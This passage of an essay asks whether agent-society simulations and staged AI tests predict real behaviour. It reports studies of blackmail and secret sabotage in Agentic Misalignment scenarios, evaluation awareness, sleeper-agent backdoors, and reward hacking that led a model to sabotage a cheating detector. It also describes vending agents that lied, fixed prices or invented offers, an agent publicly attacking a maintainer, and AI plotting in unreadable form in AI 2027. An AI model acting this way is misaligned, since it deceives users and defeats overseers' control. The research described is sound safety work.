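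Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, studied how much talking changes identical agents. They gave eight copies of one model a public budget to divide, such as a fund for community grants. Half received a briefing that favoured one set of values, and half received a different one. Each copy filled in a short personality questionnaire before and after 30 rounds of conversation. Other copies received the same briefings but didn't talk. Summed over five personality traits, the answers of the copies that talked shifted more, by 0.92 points with one budget and 0.91 with another. This is only about 0.18 points per trait, but the questionnaire had nothing to do with budgets. Five other models also shifted more on average when they talked.

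Zheng and colleagues conclude that researchers should count each group of interacting agents as a single case. Their advice is sound, but the experiment supports it less directly than the title suggests. Some copies thought alone for as many steps as the others spent talking, and they shifted by 0.69 and 0.71 points more than the copies that did nothing. That is about three-quarters of the effect of talking, and the remaining difference could be due to chance. The shifts also don't show that the agents became correlated, because agents whose personalities each moved in their own random direction would change a great deal and still be independent. The better reason for counting the group once is that its members read each other's messages, so researchers can't assume they behave independently.

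For Emergence World, the company published one run for each of its five towns. If we want to know whether a town of this kind tends to become violent, each published town is one case. The 683 crimes in the town run by Gemini count together as one case because they are not independent, since one theft can lead to many acts of revenge. Claude's town had no crime, but even if 95 per cent of such towns had some crime, a single run would have none one time in twenty. Ten runs without crime would be hard to reconcile with more than 26 per cent of such towns having crime, and 30 such runs with more than 10 per cent. The company's repeat runs strengthen the evidence, but it has not published the figures, so nobody else can say by how much. Counted the same way, Zhang and Shang's comparison of leaders' powers has 12 cases, one for each world, with six on each side.

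### What happens in a larger population?

Running a small town many times still doesn't show what would happen in a large one. In *Predicting the Scale Limits of Social Mechanisms in Agent Societies*, Wu and Xiao (2026) try to predict how large a society can get before a social mechanism, such as gossip or punishment, stops working. Their basic calculation multiplies how often the mechanism reaches a decision by how much it changes that decision. They can often work out the first number from the program's code before running the society, and they measure the second by giving agents one decision at a time.

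In one simulation, rule-following agents decide whether to give to a partner, and an agent that is treated badly tells four others chosen at random. When the population grew a hundredfold, the share of decisions for which an agent had heard relevant gossip fell from 75 to 1.3 per cent. If hearing the gossip reduces giving by 0.5, its average effect across all decisions falls from 0.375 to 0.0065, although each agent responds to gossip exactly as before. A record that every agent could read kept the information available for about 93 per cent of decisions, and punishment worked at every population size tested.

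According to Wu and Xiao, the population at which gossip fails is proportional to the number of agents each message reaches, multiplied by how long they remember it. A message that reaches four agents and lasts ten rounds should therefore work up to the same population as one that reaches eight and lasts five. This prediction was almost exactly right in a test with unlimited memory. In an earlier test, agents could remember only 20 reports, and doubling the product raised the population limit by less than a fifth, probably because new reports pushed out old ones. But Wu and Xiao also changed their definition of failure between the two tests, so memory may not explain the difference. Language-model agents also have limited memories, so the rule may not hold for them and would need to be checked.

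Wu and Xiao also tried gossip in societies of language-model agents, with one agent programmed to behave badly. Among eight agents, the gossip led to ten punishments, some of them for punishing others. Among 64 agents, it didn't affect any of 945 decisions, because the agents hardly ever heard anything about their current partner. A researcher who saw only the larger society might have concluded instead that these agents don't care about reputation.

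The wording of the message also mattered here. When agents read that five participants had reported a partner, they responded to the number of reports, and Wu and Xiao detected no further effect of population size (40 or 1,000). When the message also gave the percentage, population size did matter. Two designers could therefore give agents the same facts, word one sentence differently, and reach opposite conclusions about whether reputation works in a large society.

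Emergence World's towns had ten residents each, so the victim of a theft and the neighbours who learned of it might be most of the residents the thief would ever deal with. In a town of ten thousand, almost no one the thief met later would know about the theft unless the town kept a public record. The small town's crime rate is therefore a poor guide to the large town's, even if the agents and their instructions are identical.

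### Replacing people or studying AI

Some of these objections apply only when the agents are substitutes for people. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis et al., 2025) defends that use, and its claim is about what the method could become. It defines such simulations as producing accurate and verifiable data that researchers can treat as if it came from human subjects. This definition already requires the critics' main demand, evidence that the data match what people do. A review that finds weak validation in today's papers therefore counts against current practice but doesn't refute the defence.

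The two sides disagree about how far to trust the method now. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) argues that researchers should limit their claims to what present models can support, mainly because models drift towards an average person, which makes the simulated population less varied than a real one. Better models might fix this, but they may also recognise more experiments. The PIMMUR auditors suggest using models trained only on old texts, so that the training data wouldn't include later studies. Larooij and Törnberg are sceptical about most of the existing work but see one advantage in language-model agents. Unlike birds in a flock, people name the patterns they are part of and then react to them, and agents that use language might do the same.

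The PIMMUR auditors say explicitly that their principles don't apply when the subject is a group of machines. A lack of variety among the agents may even be realistic then, because a company could deploy ten thousand copies of one model. The correlation between agents would be one of the most important things to measure, since similar agents might all sell the same shares in the same minute, while independent ones would make different mistakes at different times.

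Even when language-model agents are studied as AI systems rather than as substitutes for people, a single run of a town is a small sample, and a result from ten agents may not hold for ten thousand. If the instructions push agents towards conflict, we still can't say that the conflict arose by itself. The difference of 76 points between two layouts becomes a fact about GPT-5.2 rather than a flaw in the substitute, but it means that we can't say how such agents will cooperate without knowing how their owners will write the instructions. An agent that recognises a textbook game may also act differently when it is bargaining over a real contract.

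Finally, the systems change. Wu and Xiao found that the share of agents who gave to a partner they knew nothing about rose from roughly 0.6 to 0.93 within days, under the same model name. The direction of some effects was more stable, and agents still gave less to a partner with a bad report. Wu and Xiao therefore state the model and date with every level they report. Anyone predicting how often the next generation of agents will cooperate has more reason to rely on the factors that raised or lowered cooperation than on the level measured today, but the effects of those factors also need to be checked again with the new model.

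## Do staged tests of present AI systems tell us about later ones?

A developer who wants to know whether next year's AI system will deceive its users can only test this year's, usually in an invented situation. To apply the results to next year's system, the developer has to assume that the invented situation is similar enough to a real one and that this year's system is similar enough to next year's.

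| | Staged situation | Real situation |
|---|---|---|
| Present system | What a test measures today | What the system does at work today |
| Later system | What the same test will measure once the system exists | What the developer wants to know |

Comparing the cells in a row shows whether a test predicts real behaviour, and comparing those in a column shows whether one system's behaviour predicts the next's. Suppose a model cheats in 20 per cent of simulated sales and in 20 per cent of similar real ones. The test is a good guide to that model, but the developer may train the next one differently, and it may cheat constantly or not at all. Suppose instead that five successive models each cheat in 20 per cent of simulated sales. The sixth probably will too, but if none of the five ever cheated a real customer, the pattern predicts only what the sixth will do in the simulation.

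Even with both kinds of evidence, the developer could be wrong about the bottom right cell. A later model may be better at telling a test from real work, so a test that was accurate for the present model may not be for its successor.

### A simulated shop and a real one

The startup Andon Labs has put AI agents in charge of both simulated and real businesses. In its *Vending-Bench* simulation (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), a language-model agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to run a vending machine. The agent finds suppliers, orders stock by email and sets prices. Another language model writes the suppliers' replies, and a formula determines how much customers buy. The formula uses each product's normal price, its usual daily sales and how sharply sales fall when the price rises, then adjusts for things like the weather and the day of the week.

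For example, suppose customers can respond to a higher price by buying less, but can't ask for a discount. A drink normally costs $2 and sells six times a day, and each 1 per cent increase in price reduces sales by 1.5 per cent. At $2.40, a 20 per cent increase, sales fall by 30 per cent to 4.2 a day, and daily revenue falls from $12 to about $10.

Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. But every model had runs that went badly wrong. In one, Claude acted as if a delivery had arrived when it hadn't, failed to stock the machine and tried to close the business. When the daily fee continued, it tried to contact the FBI.

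In early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a real shop from a small fridge in Anthropic's San Francisco office, in an experiment called Project Vend. The shop lost money. Employees could write to the agent, and they soon talked it into discounts and free goods. It also sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, told customers to send money to an account that didn't exist, and ignored an offer of $100 for drinks that cost $15. At one point it claimed to be a person in a blue blazer and tried to send alarmed emails to the company's security team.

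Vending-Bench had shown that an agent could run a business sensibly for a while, then act on an imagined event and call for help, as the real shop's agent later did. The discounts did not appear in Vending-Bench, because its customers couldn't talk. The comparison is imperfect because the real shop used a newer model and was partly staged, with Andon Labs playing the wholesalers that the agent emailed.

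Anthropic's second-phase *Project Vend* report (2025) describes a much better shopkeeper. The agent had newer models and better tools, and it mostly stopped having weeks with losses. One of the most useful changes was making it check prices and delivery times before promising anything. But it was still easy to fool. It was willing to fix a price for onions to be delivered months later, a kind of contract that American law has banned since 1958. It also announced that an employee had been elected chief executive after another employee made an unsupported claim about a vote. Anthropic says that simulations "only get you so far", and someone designing one would be unlikely to include either situation.

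According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs made the newer version of its simulation harder by adding dishonest suppliers and other difficulties from real deployments. This should make it a better guide to how AI systems run real vending machines, but the company has since moved on to larger businesses.

Petersson told Lichtenberg in June 2026 that he didn't think humans could do much better than the office machine (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*). He has an interest in saying so, and a trial with about 25 journalists at Fortune went less well. When the agent received dozens of requests at once, it recorded purchases it hadn't made, then ordered everything the night before the goods were needed. This closely resembles the delivery mistake in Vending-Bench.

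Andon Labs also opened a store in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm, both with AI managers and human staff. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports that after five months the store had just over $60,000 left of its original $100,000 and had taken in about $20,000. The manager may not be to blame for all of this, because Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) gives the rent as $7,500 a month. That is $37,500 over five months, which would account for most of the fall if it came out of the budget. Tuutti's *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (2026) reports that the café makes fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many of those days running the AI costs at least as much as the café takes in.

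One of the café's mistakes could not have happened in Vending-Bench, which calculates sales once a day and has no opening hours. Petersson (2026), in a talk also titled *Vending-Bench*, says that the team asked the manager to justify the café's hours, and it replied that they were ideal because the café had never made any sales outside them.

### Ruthless in the simulation, generous in the shop

Agents also misbehaved differently in the simulated and real businesses. Petersson reports that agents competing in the simulation fixed prices and told suppliers about cheaper offers that didn't exist. The agents running real machines mostly misbehaved by being too eager to please. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven machines with more than 500 users. Almost all the deception it found involved agents inventing something to satisfy a customer. One agent also agreed to sell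 a Tesla Cybertruck for $1.

The AI store manager in San Francisco was lenient too. It let 27 late arrivals pass without a warning, according to etailment. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that by the time the manager dismissed someone, the worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts and the manager had forgotten the policy it wrote.

The real machines in the 2025 report ran older models and had no nearby competitor to fix prices with, so comparing them with simulated ones does not show that simulations make agents look worse than they are. To separate the effect of the simulation from the effects of the model and the opportunity to fix prices, researchers would have to run the same model in a real market with rivals, where price-fixing would harm real customers.

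### When the model suspects a test

*Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic's best-known staged test, gave 16 models from several developers the role of email assistant at an invented company. The model learned that it was about to be replaced, or that its goal conflicted with the company's, and had an opportunity to respond harmfully. In one scenario, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose blackmail in 96 per cent of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80 per cent.

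In another version, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was a test. It made the harmful choice in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it said it was being tested. A model's recognition that it is being tested is called evaluation awareness. The simple agents that learned to disable an off switch in DeepMind's gridworld had no concept of a test, but language models are trained on text that describes many tests.

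Evaluation awareness can change a test's result even if the model would behave exactly as before in real use. Suppose a model makes the harmful choice at the two rates above and believes half the runs are real. The test then gives an overall rate of

0.5 × 55.1 + 0.5 × 6.5 = 30.8 per cent

If the model comes to believe that only a tenth of the runs are real, the rate falls to 11.4 per cent. The model is just as likely as before to do harm when it thinks a situation is real, but the developer might think it has become much safer.

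Evaluation awareness, a model's tendency to treat its situation as a possible test, can increase during training. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, reported that it rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent in one experimental training run. Such figures usually count the trials in which the model's output mentions that it may be in a test, so they can miss awareness that the output doesn't reveal.

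*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) measured it again in new scenarios. In one, an agent at an AI company objects to an experiment its human colleagues have decided to run. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly undermined the experiment in 11 of 20 runs, and said in 12 of 20 that the situation might be a test. Gemini 3.5 Flash said this in five runs, and the models from other developers each said it in at most two.

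But suspicion didn't make Gemini 3.1 Pro behave better. It secretly undermined the experiment in seven of the 12 runs in which it mentioned a test and four of the other eight. The difference is too small to mean much, but it is far from the fall from 55 to 6.5 per cent in the earlier study. In Vending-Bench, suspicion seems to have made at least one model's reasoning worse. Petersson says that Claude Fable 5 considered withholding a customer's refund because the customer was simulated and couldn't be harmed.

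A model that suspects it is being tested may behave well, as people do in an exam, or badly, as people do in a video game. Because the effect can go either way, researchers need to find out for each model and scenario whether the test makes the model look better or worse behaved than it would otherwise be.

One remedy is to start with a real situation. Andon Labs copies the history of one of its businesses, then continues it as a simulation. The agent remembers real customers and orders, and Petersson reports much less apparent suspicion, especially in the first few turns. The method also helps estimate how often something that has happened once would happen again. After a radio station run by Gemini played a listener's request for a song strongly associated with Nazi marches, the company copied the station and repeated the request 25 times with each of four models. Grok 4.3 played the song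 in over 90 per cent of trials and Gemini 3.5 Flash in about half, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never did.

These estimates are better than the original event could give, but they apply to one request at one station. Everything after the copy is still simulated, and a longer trial gives the model more chances to detect that.

### Are the situations too contrived?

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers don't want, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. The chimpanzee Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, and researchers took this as evidence of real language. The psychologist Herbert Terrace had high hopes for his own chimpanzee, Nim, until he recorded and counted every interaction. He found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting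 Nim, whose longest "sentence" was 16 signs begging for an orange.

Summerfield and colleagues, of the UK government's AI Security Institute, see similar weaknesses in the AI research. They say it relies too much on striking anecdotes and lacks proper control conditions and a clear enough definition of scheming. Researchers also describe models in terms of human motives without ruling out more ordinary explanations. Summerfield and colleagues accept that scheming may be a serious risk, which is why they want better evidence.

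Some AI researchers openly encourage the behavior they are testing for. Summerfield and colleagues describe one study in which researchers told the model to achieve its goal at all costs because nothing else mattered. The model then sometimes disabled a system meant to oversee it. This may show that the model has a dangerous goal of its own, or only that it takes instructions literally. The instructions in Emergence World similarly encouraged some of the crimes. A control condition without the instruction would help to separate these explanations. If the model disabled the oversight system just as often in that condition, obedience would be a poor explanation.

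The 2026 study by Lynch and colleagues addresses part of this criticism. They ran the scenario about the disputed experiment 20 times with each of 12 models and published all 240 transcripts. They also distinguish secret sabotage from interference that the agent told the team about. Ten of the other 11 models interfered but always told the team. The eleventh, Kimi K2.6, also acted secretly once.

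However, they found their scenarios by searching for misconduct, and adjusted this one by trying it on a few models, especially Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Lynch and colleagues warn that other models may look better only because nobody searched as hard for situations in which they misbehave. The samples are also small. A model that never sabotages anything in 20 runs could still commit sabotage in up to 16 per cent of runs, by the method they use for their error margins.

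They defend such case studies as a way to give developers specific failures to measure and prevent. A case study can do this even if the situation is unusual, just as a crash test is useful although few drivers hit a concrete block. But to predict how many people will die on the roads, we also need to know how often the tested situation arises.

Suppose that an agent would commit sabotage in 55 per cent of situations like the one in the study, and that one job in 100,000 involves such a situation. A company whose agents do a million jobs a day would have five or six cases of sabotage daily. If only one job in a billion involved such a situation, the company would have about one case every five years. Nobody has measured this frequency, so the critics are right that 55 per cent is not a prediction, but a contrived situation could still matter if agents do enough jobs.

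### Giving a model the feared trait on purpose

All these tests use models as their developers made them. Researchers sometimes train a present model to have a dangerous trait that may otherwise appear only in later systems, so that they can study it. They call the result a "model organism", a term from biology.

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told that it was 2024. They then applied the usual kinds of safety training. The hidden behaviour often survived, especially in the largest models, and one kind of training made some models better at hiding it. If a later system acquired such a trait, its developer might fail to remove it. But the study doesn't show whether a system would acquire the trait, because the researchers put it there. A trait that arose in another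 way might also be easier or harder to remove.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic later tried to produce misconduct less directly. They gave a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where cheating earned a high score. The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When asked to work on a program for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the program about 12 per cent of the time.

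This is better evidence that a feared trait could arise without anyone asking for it, because the sabotage was a side effect of training. But it still supports only a conditional claim, since the researchers supplied the knowledge of how to cheat and chose tasks that made cheating possible. They also found that telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting largely prevented the wider misconduct. Whether a later system has the trait may therefore depend on training details that its developer hasn't decided yet.

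Successive versions of Claude show how much such decisions can matter. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) says that Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview had all used deception to make money in the simulation. The company found no deception of that kind in Opus 4.8, which still fixed prices, though less than earlier models, and earned less. Petersson connects the lower earnings to Anthropic's decision to drop a part of training meant to develop business skills. About two months later, TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reported that Opus 5 had earned a record average of $11,182 while inventing offers from suppliers.

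Tests of Opus 4.7 alone would have led to a wrong prediction about its successor, as would tests of Opus 4.8 alone about Opus 5. The test stayed much the same, so the mistake would have been to assume that each model would behave like the one before it. Lynch and colleagues note that Anthropic has also greatly reduced misconduct in the original blackmail scenarios. Developers can train a model to pass a test they know about, which makes an old test a poor guide to new models even if it was once a good one.

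### When agents misbehave outside a test

Anthropic knew of no similar case in real use when it published the 2025 study, according to an extract that *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) used in a survey. Lynch and colleagues now cite one from early 2026. A volunteer who maintains a software project rejected an agent's code, and the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind.

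The incident shows that an agent can try to coerce someone when no researcher has arranged the situation. Before it happened, a critic could say that such behaviour occurred only in invented companies. The incident also involved a 2026 agent, whereas the original tests used 2025 models, so it is some evidence that test results carry over to later systems as well as to real situations.

This case doesn't confirm the rates in those tests. The agent wasn't trying to avoid being replaced, and it used a public attack instead of a secret threat. An agent's owner can also shape its personality, as on Moltbook, so the behaviour may have come partly from a person. Agents that accept a rejection don't make the news, so we can't tell whether this was one case in a hundred or one in ten million.

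The lack of incidents is just as hard to interpret. By August 2025, Andon Labs had not seen any of its vending machine agents refuse maintenance or resist being shut down. This is reassuring about the routine running of a small shop, but the agents had probably never faced the kind of conflict that the invented company was designed to create. In the trial at Fortune, the agent did refuse when a journalist told it to terminate itself and hand control to a human, but the journalist was a customer, and an agent that any customer could switch off would be of little use to its owner.

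To compare real and staged rates, companies would have to record how often their agents face such conflicts and what the agents do each time, including when they do nothing wrong.

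## When does a simulation improve a forecast?

A staged test may show that an agent commits sabotage in 55 per cent of runs, but predicting how many cases will occur in practice also requires knowing how often such a situation arises. Every simulation shows what would happen if its assumptions held, so a forecast based on it also requires an estimate of how probable those assumptions are.

### The numbers that no run can supply

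Suppose two forecasters want to know whether AI will replace most programmers by a certain date. They share a simulation and run it under three sets of assumptions. AI replaces most programmers in 90 per cent of runs if AI research speeds itself up, in 20 per cent if progress stays steady, and in none if progress stalls. Each forecaster multiplies each result by the probability of its assumptions, called the weight, and adds up the products.

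| | Speeds up | Steady | Stalls | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result of the runs | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0 | |
| First forecaster's weights | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 51% |
| Second forecaster's weights | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 24% |

Running the simulation more times makes only the first row more precise. Increasing the number of runs from 100 to 10,000 reduces the standard error of the 0.9 figure from 0.03 to 0.003, but the forecasters still disagree by 27 percentage points.

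In Monte Carlo forecasting, the modeller chooses a range of values for each uncertain input and assigns a probability to each value. A computer draws a value for every input, runs the model, and repeats this thousands of times. The forecast is the share of runs in which the outcome occurs. If the program uses the first forecaster's weights, the programmers will be replaced in about 51 per cent of runs. That figure depends on weights the forecaster chose before the first run, although it looks like a discovery.

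Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast, *Biological Anchors*, shows how much one input can matter. Cotra estimated the computing power needed to train a transformative AI from several comparisons with the brain and with evolution, which she weighted by judgement. According to a retrospective quoted in a comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, her forecast was close on spending and on the price of computing power. But she assumed that algorithms would improve by 30 per cent a year, and the actual figure was about 200 per cent. Over five years, algorithms would become 3.7 times as good at the first rate and 243 times as good at the second.

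### Why a detailed story is improbable

Many forecasts about AI are stories in which one event leads to the next. A story comes true only if every part does, so it can't be more probable than its least probable part. If a story has ten steps and each has a 90 per cent chance of happening given the earlier ones, the whole story has a 35 per cent chance of coming true. At 80 per cent per step, the chance is 11 per cent.

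People often judge a story more likely when it has more detail, because the detail makes it easier to imagine. In the early 1980s, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off relations. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then break off relations. The second group gave the higher probability, even though its story required an invasion as well as the break in relations.

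An unlikely scenario can still have a likely outcome if many other scenarios lead to the same outcome. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps in one scenario doesn't give the probability of its outcome, because it leaves out those other scenarios.

### Can evidence settle the weights?

The two forecasters can move closer together if their three sets of assumptions lead to different results that they can soon observe. Suppose rapid progress next year has a probability of 0.6 if research is speeding itself up, 0.3 if progress is steady, and 0.1 if it is stalling. If they observe rapid progress, each forecaster multiplies the old weights by these probabilities, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The first forecaster's estimate rises from 51 to 70 per cent, and the second's from 24 to 48. If progress is rapid again the following year, and that year counts as separate evidence, the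 estimates reach 80 and 68 per cent, which narrows the gap from the original 27 points to about 13.

Both forecasters can use the simulation to decide in advance what to look for, which helps in a way that more runs could not. But this works only if the assumptions lead to different early results. In the models of AI research speeding itself up, progress that later accelerates can look much the same for the first two years as progress that later slows down. An observation that is about equally likely in both cases hardly changes the weights.

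Weather forecasters can compare each day's forecast with the next day's weather. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) list ways AGI forecasters are worse off. No forecast of AGI's arrival has come due, so nobody has a track record. AI systems quickly reach the top scores on the tests used to measure progress, or developers tune their systems to do well on them. Small teams build most of the influential forecasting models, and outsiders have not systematically tried to reproduce their results or find errors in the code.

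The outcome is also hard to define. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey of AI researchers whose median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. These targets sound alike, but the second also requires employers to adopt the machines. A forecaster who doesn't say which target a simulation is about can't tell later whether the forecast was right.

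Sarma and colleagues treat the recent move towards earlier dates as a strong signal because it appears in surveys, prediction markets and models of computing power. They call these methods independent, but warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same errors. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the three methods were fully independent. Their review summarises other people's work, and language models drafted most of it under human direction.

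### World3 after fifty years

We have to look outside AI for a simulated future with a long record. *The Limits to Growth* (1972), by Donella Meadows and colleagues, simulated the world from 1900 to 2100 using World3, a set of equations linking population, industry, food, pollution and nonrenewable resources. In the standard run, resources become harder to extract, so industry spends more and more capital on extracting them. Industrial output then falls during the twenty-first century, and population falls after it. When Meadows and colleagues doubled the resources, growth lasted longer, but pollution ended it.

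*The Limits to Growth* presented its simulation runs as tendencies of the system, not exact predictions. Critics at the University of Sussex soon showed that adding enough steady technical progress to the equations could postpone the simulated collapse indefinitely. The two sides disagreed about how likely technology was to keep improving fast enough.

In *Update to Limits to Growth* (2021), Gaya Herrington compared data on ten variables with four World3 scenarios. The closest matches were a scenario with doubled resources, which ends in collapse, and one with rapid technical progress, which has a milder decline. The worst match was the scenario in which people deliberately limit growth and the world stabilises. Some of the comparisons are rough. For example, World3 treats pollution as a single quantity, so Herrington had to use carbon dioxide and plastic as substitutes.

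Matching fifty years of data is impressive for any simulation, and the data count against the stable scenario. But the two scenarios that match best end differently, and all the scenarios looked much alike for most of those fifty years. A simple projection of economic growth would also have matched several variables well, without including a collapse. The record is therefore much more informative about the growth phase than about what comes after it.

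In 2023, Arjuna Nebel and colleagues adjusted World3's settings to fit more recent data. The new version still produces a collapse, with some of the peaks a little later, so the collapse doesn't depend on the exact settings of 1972. But they kept the structure of the equations and chose the settings to match the data, so the result isn't a new test of the equations.

### How AI 2027 has fared

The AI 2027 scenario contains enough dates and figures for people to check it. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project concludes that the quantities it had predicted for 2025 moved at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, and that most of its qualitative predictions were on schedule. In July 2026, a preliminary reading put the pace nearer 75 per cent.

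| | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Annualised revenue of the leading company in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 (OpenAI) |
| Lead over other American companies | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The overall figure depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 graded predictions are about computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84. The authors average by category because they are more uncertain about what AI can do with a given amount of computing power than about the amount itself. The reason is sensible, but the choice affects the dates. The scenario, published in April 2025, has AI advancing from fully automated coding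 to superintelligence during 2027. At 65 per cent of that pace, superintelligence arrives in mid-2029, and at 84 per cent, about a year earlier. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the authors put superintelligence in mid-2030.

One prediction has two grades because the graph published with the scenario contained an error. AI's time horizon on coding tasks, at an 80 per cent success rate, grew at 1.04 times the pace in a central run of the forecasters' model, but at only 0.66 times the pace in the published graph. The first grade is the better guide to the model, and the second measures how well the published forecast did.

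The prediction of how much AI speeds up AI research has a similar problem. In a comment on an article by Second Thoughts, one of the graders explains that it received only 17 per cent mostly because the project had revised its estimate of the starting point. Suppose a forecaster predicts a rise from 1.3 to 1.6, then learns that the starting value was really 1.1 and that the value has now reached 1.35. The rise is 0.05 of the predicted 0.3, or 17 per cent, when measured from the original starting point, but 0.25 of 0.3, or 83 per cent, when measured from the corrected one.

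*Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside assessment, found the scenario roughly one month ahead of reality at the end of September 2025. The predictions it checked had looked only about four months ahead, so a one-month delay is substantial. Something that takes five months instead of four is moving at 80 per cent of the predicted pace.

*AI 2027 Tracker* follows 53 predictions from the scenario and is maintained by an AI consultant in Hamburg with no connection to the scenario's authors. After about a year, it counted 27 as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track, and four as behind. Another 13 were only beginning to emerge, and nine were not yet testable. The success rate is 51 per cent of all the predictions, or 87 per cent of those with a clear result. The tracker bases its standards partly on the authors' own grading, so the two assessments are not fully independent. It also found that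 predictions about security and government tended to come true earlier than those about general ability. For example, about a year before a comparable system appears in the scenario, Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of unknown security flaws.

To tell whether writing a detailed scenario improved the predictions, we need to compare them with forecasts people made without one. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey that allows a rough comparison. According to the AI Futures Project, the survey's respondents, like the scenario, overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, predicting 88 per cent by the end of 2025 when the best score was 81. They underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half, whereas the scenario was only slightly too low for OpenAI. This slightly favours the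 scenario, but the two sets of forecasts covered different quantities and dates.

The grades are also weak evidence for or against the scenario's most dramatic claim, that progress accelerates once AI does most of the research. In the scenario, AI does not yet do most of the research in 2025, so the grades mainly measure how well its authors extended existing trends. As with World3, someone who expects the acceleration and someone who doesn't could have made similar predictions for the first year. Its authors considered the scenario's dates earlier than their median forecast, so a slow 2025 didn't prove their probabilities wrong. They moved their dates later during that year and have since moved them earlier again, most recently by a small amount in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

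### Can a simulated crowd beat a single question?

Forecasts that come due within weeks are better for testing simulated populations. In *SOCIOVERSE2*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) use language-model agents as households and firms to estimate two economic indices, one of consumer confidence and one of purchasing managers' views of business. They call this nowcasting, or estimating a current figure before it is published. They choose months after the model's training data ends, so the model can't have memorized the answers.

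An accurate estimate would not by itself show that the simulated people were useful, because simpler methods might be just as accurate. A month's consumer confidence is usually close to the previous month's, so repeating the last published figure may work well. Someone could also give the language model the same news and ask it directly for the index. The simulation improves the forecast only if its errors are smaller than those of both methods, over enough months to rule out luck.

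In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave each transcript to a separate language-model agent. The agents predicted their subjects' answers to a long-running social survey 85 per cent as accurately as the subjects repeated their own answers two weeks later. Agents that knew only a person's demographic details reached 71 per cent. The interviews therefore improved the predictions, but the agents answered separately, so the study didn't test whether letting them interact would help too.

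The same year, Luke Hewitt and colleagues had GPT-4 imitate Americans taking part in 70 survey experiments. The simulated effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, and the correlation was at least as high for experiments that were still unpublished when the model's training ended. This is strong evidence that a model can predict how people will respond to a message in a survey. The agents again had no contact with each other. A simulated society has to add something through conversation, imitation or trade. Researchers can test whether it does by comparing the same agents with and without contact on questions that have since been answered.

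### When people read the forecast

Unlike a weather forecast, a forecast about society can change what it predicts, because it can change what people do. According to Sarma and colleagues, optimistic forecasts about AI may attract money and talent that speed up its development, while pessimistic ones may reduce investment. Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at regular intervals, became a target that the industry planned around, and Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

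Other forecasts succeed when people act on them and prevent the predicted outcome. In the worse of AI 2027's two endings, AI systems think and communicate in a form that people can't read, which makes them more capable but lets them plot unnoticed. In the better one, the companies make them use English. *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post by a coauthor of the scenario, expresses the hope that researchers facing this decision will remember how the story ended. If they do, and no disaster follows, a grader may mark the worse ending as a failed prediction. We would have trouble telling whether the warning had prevented a disaster or the danger had never existed.

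Törnberg and Uitermark (2026), in *Social Physics in the Age of Generative AI*, think this is a reason not to model society as a physical system. Nations and markets exist only while people believe in them, and those people can read a study of themselves and change what they do. Törnberg and Uitermark conclude that there can be no social laws in the strong sense. They also object that a model like Schelling's takes two groups and their preferences as given, when a serious study of segregation would have to explain them.

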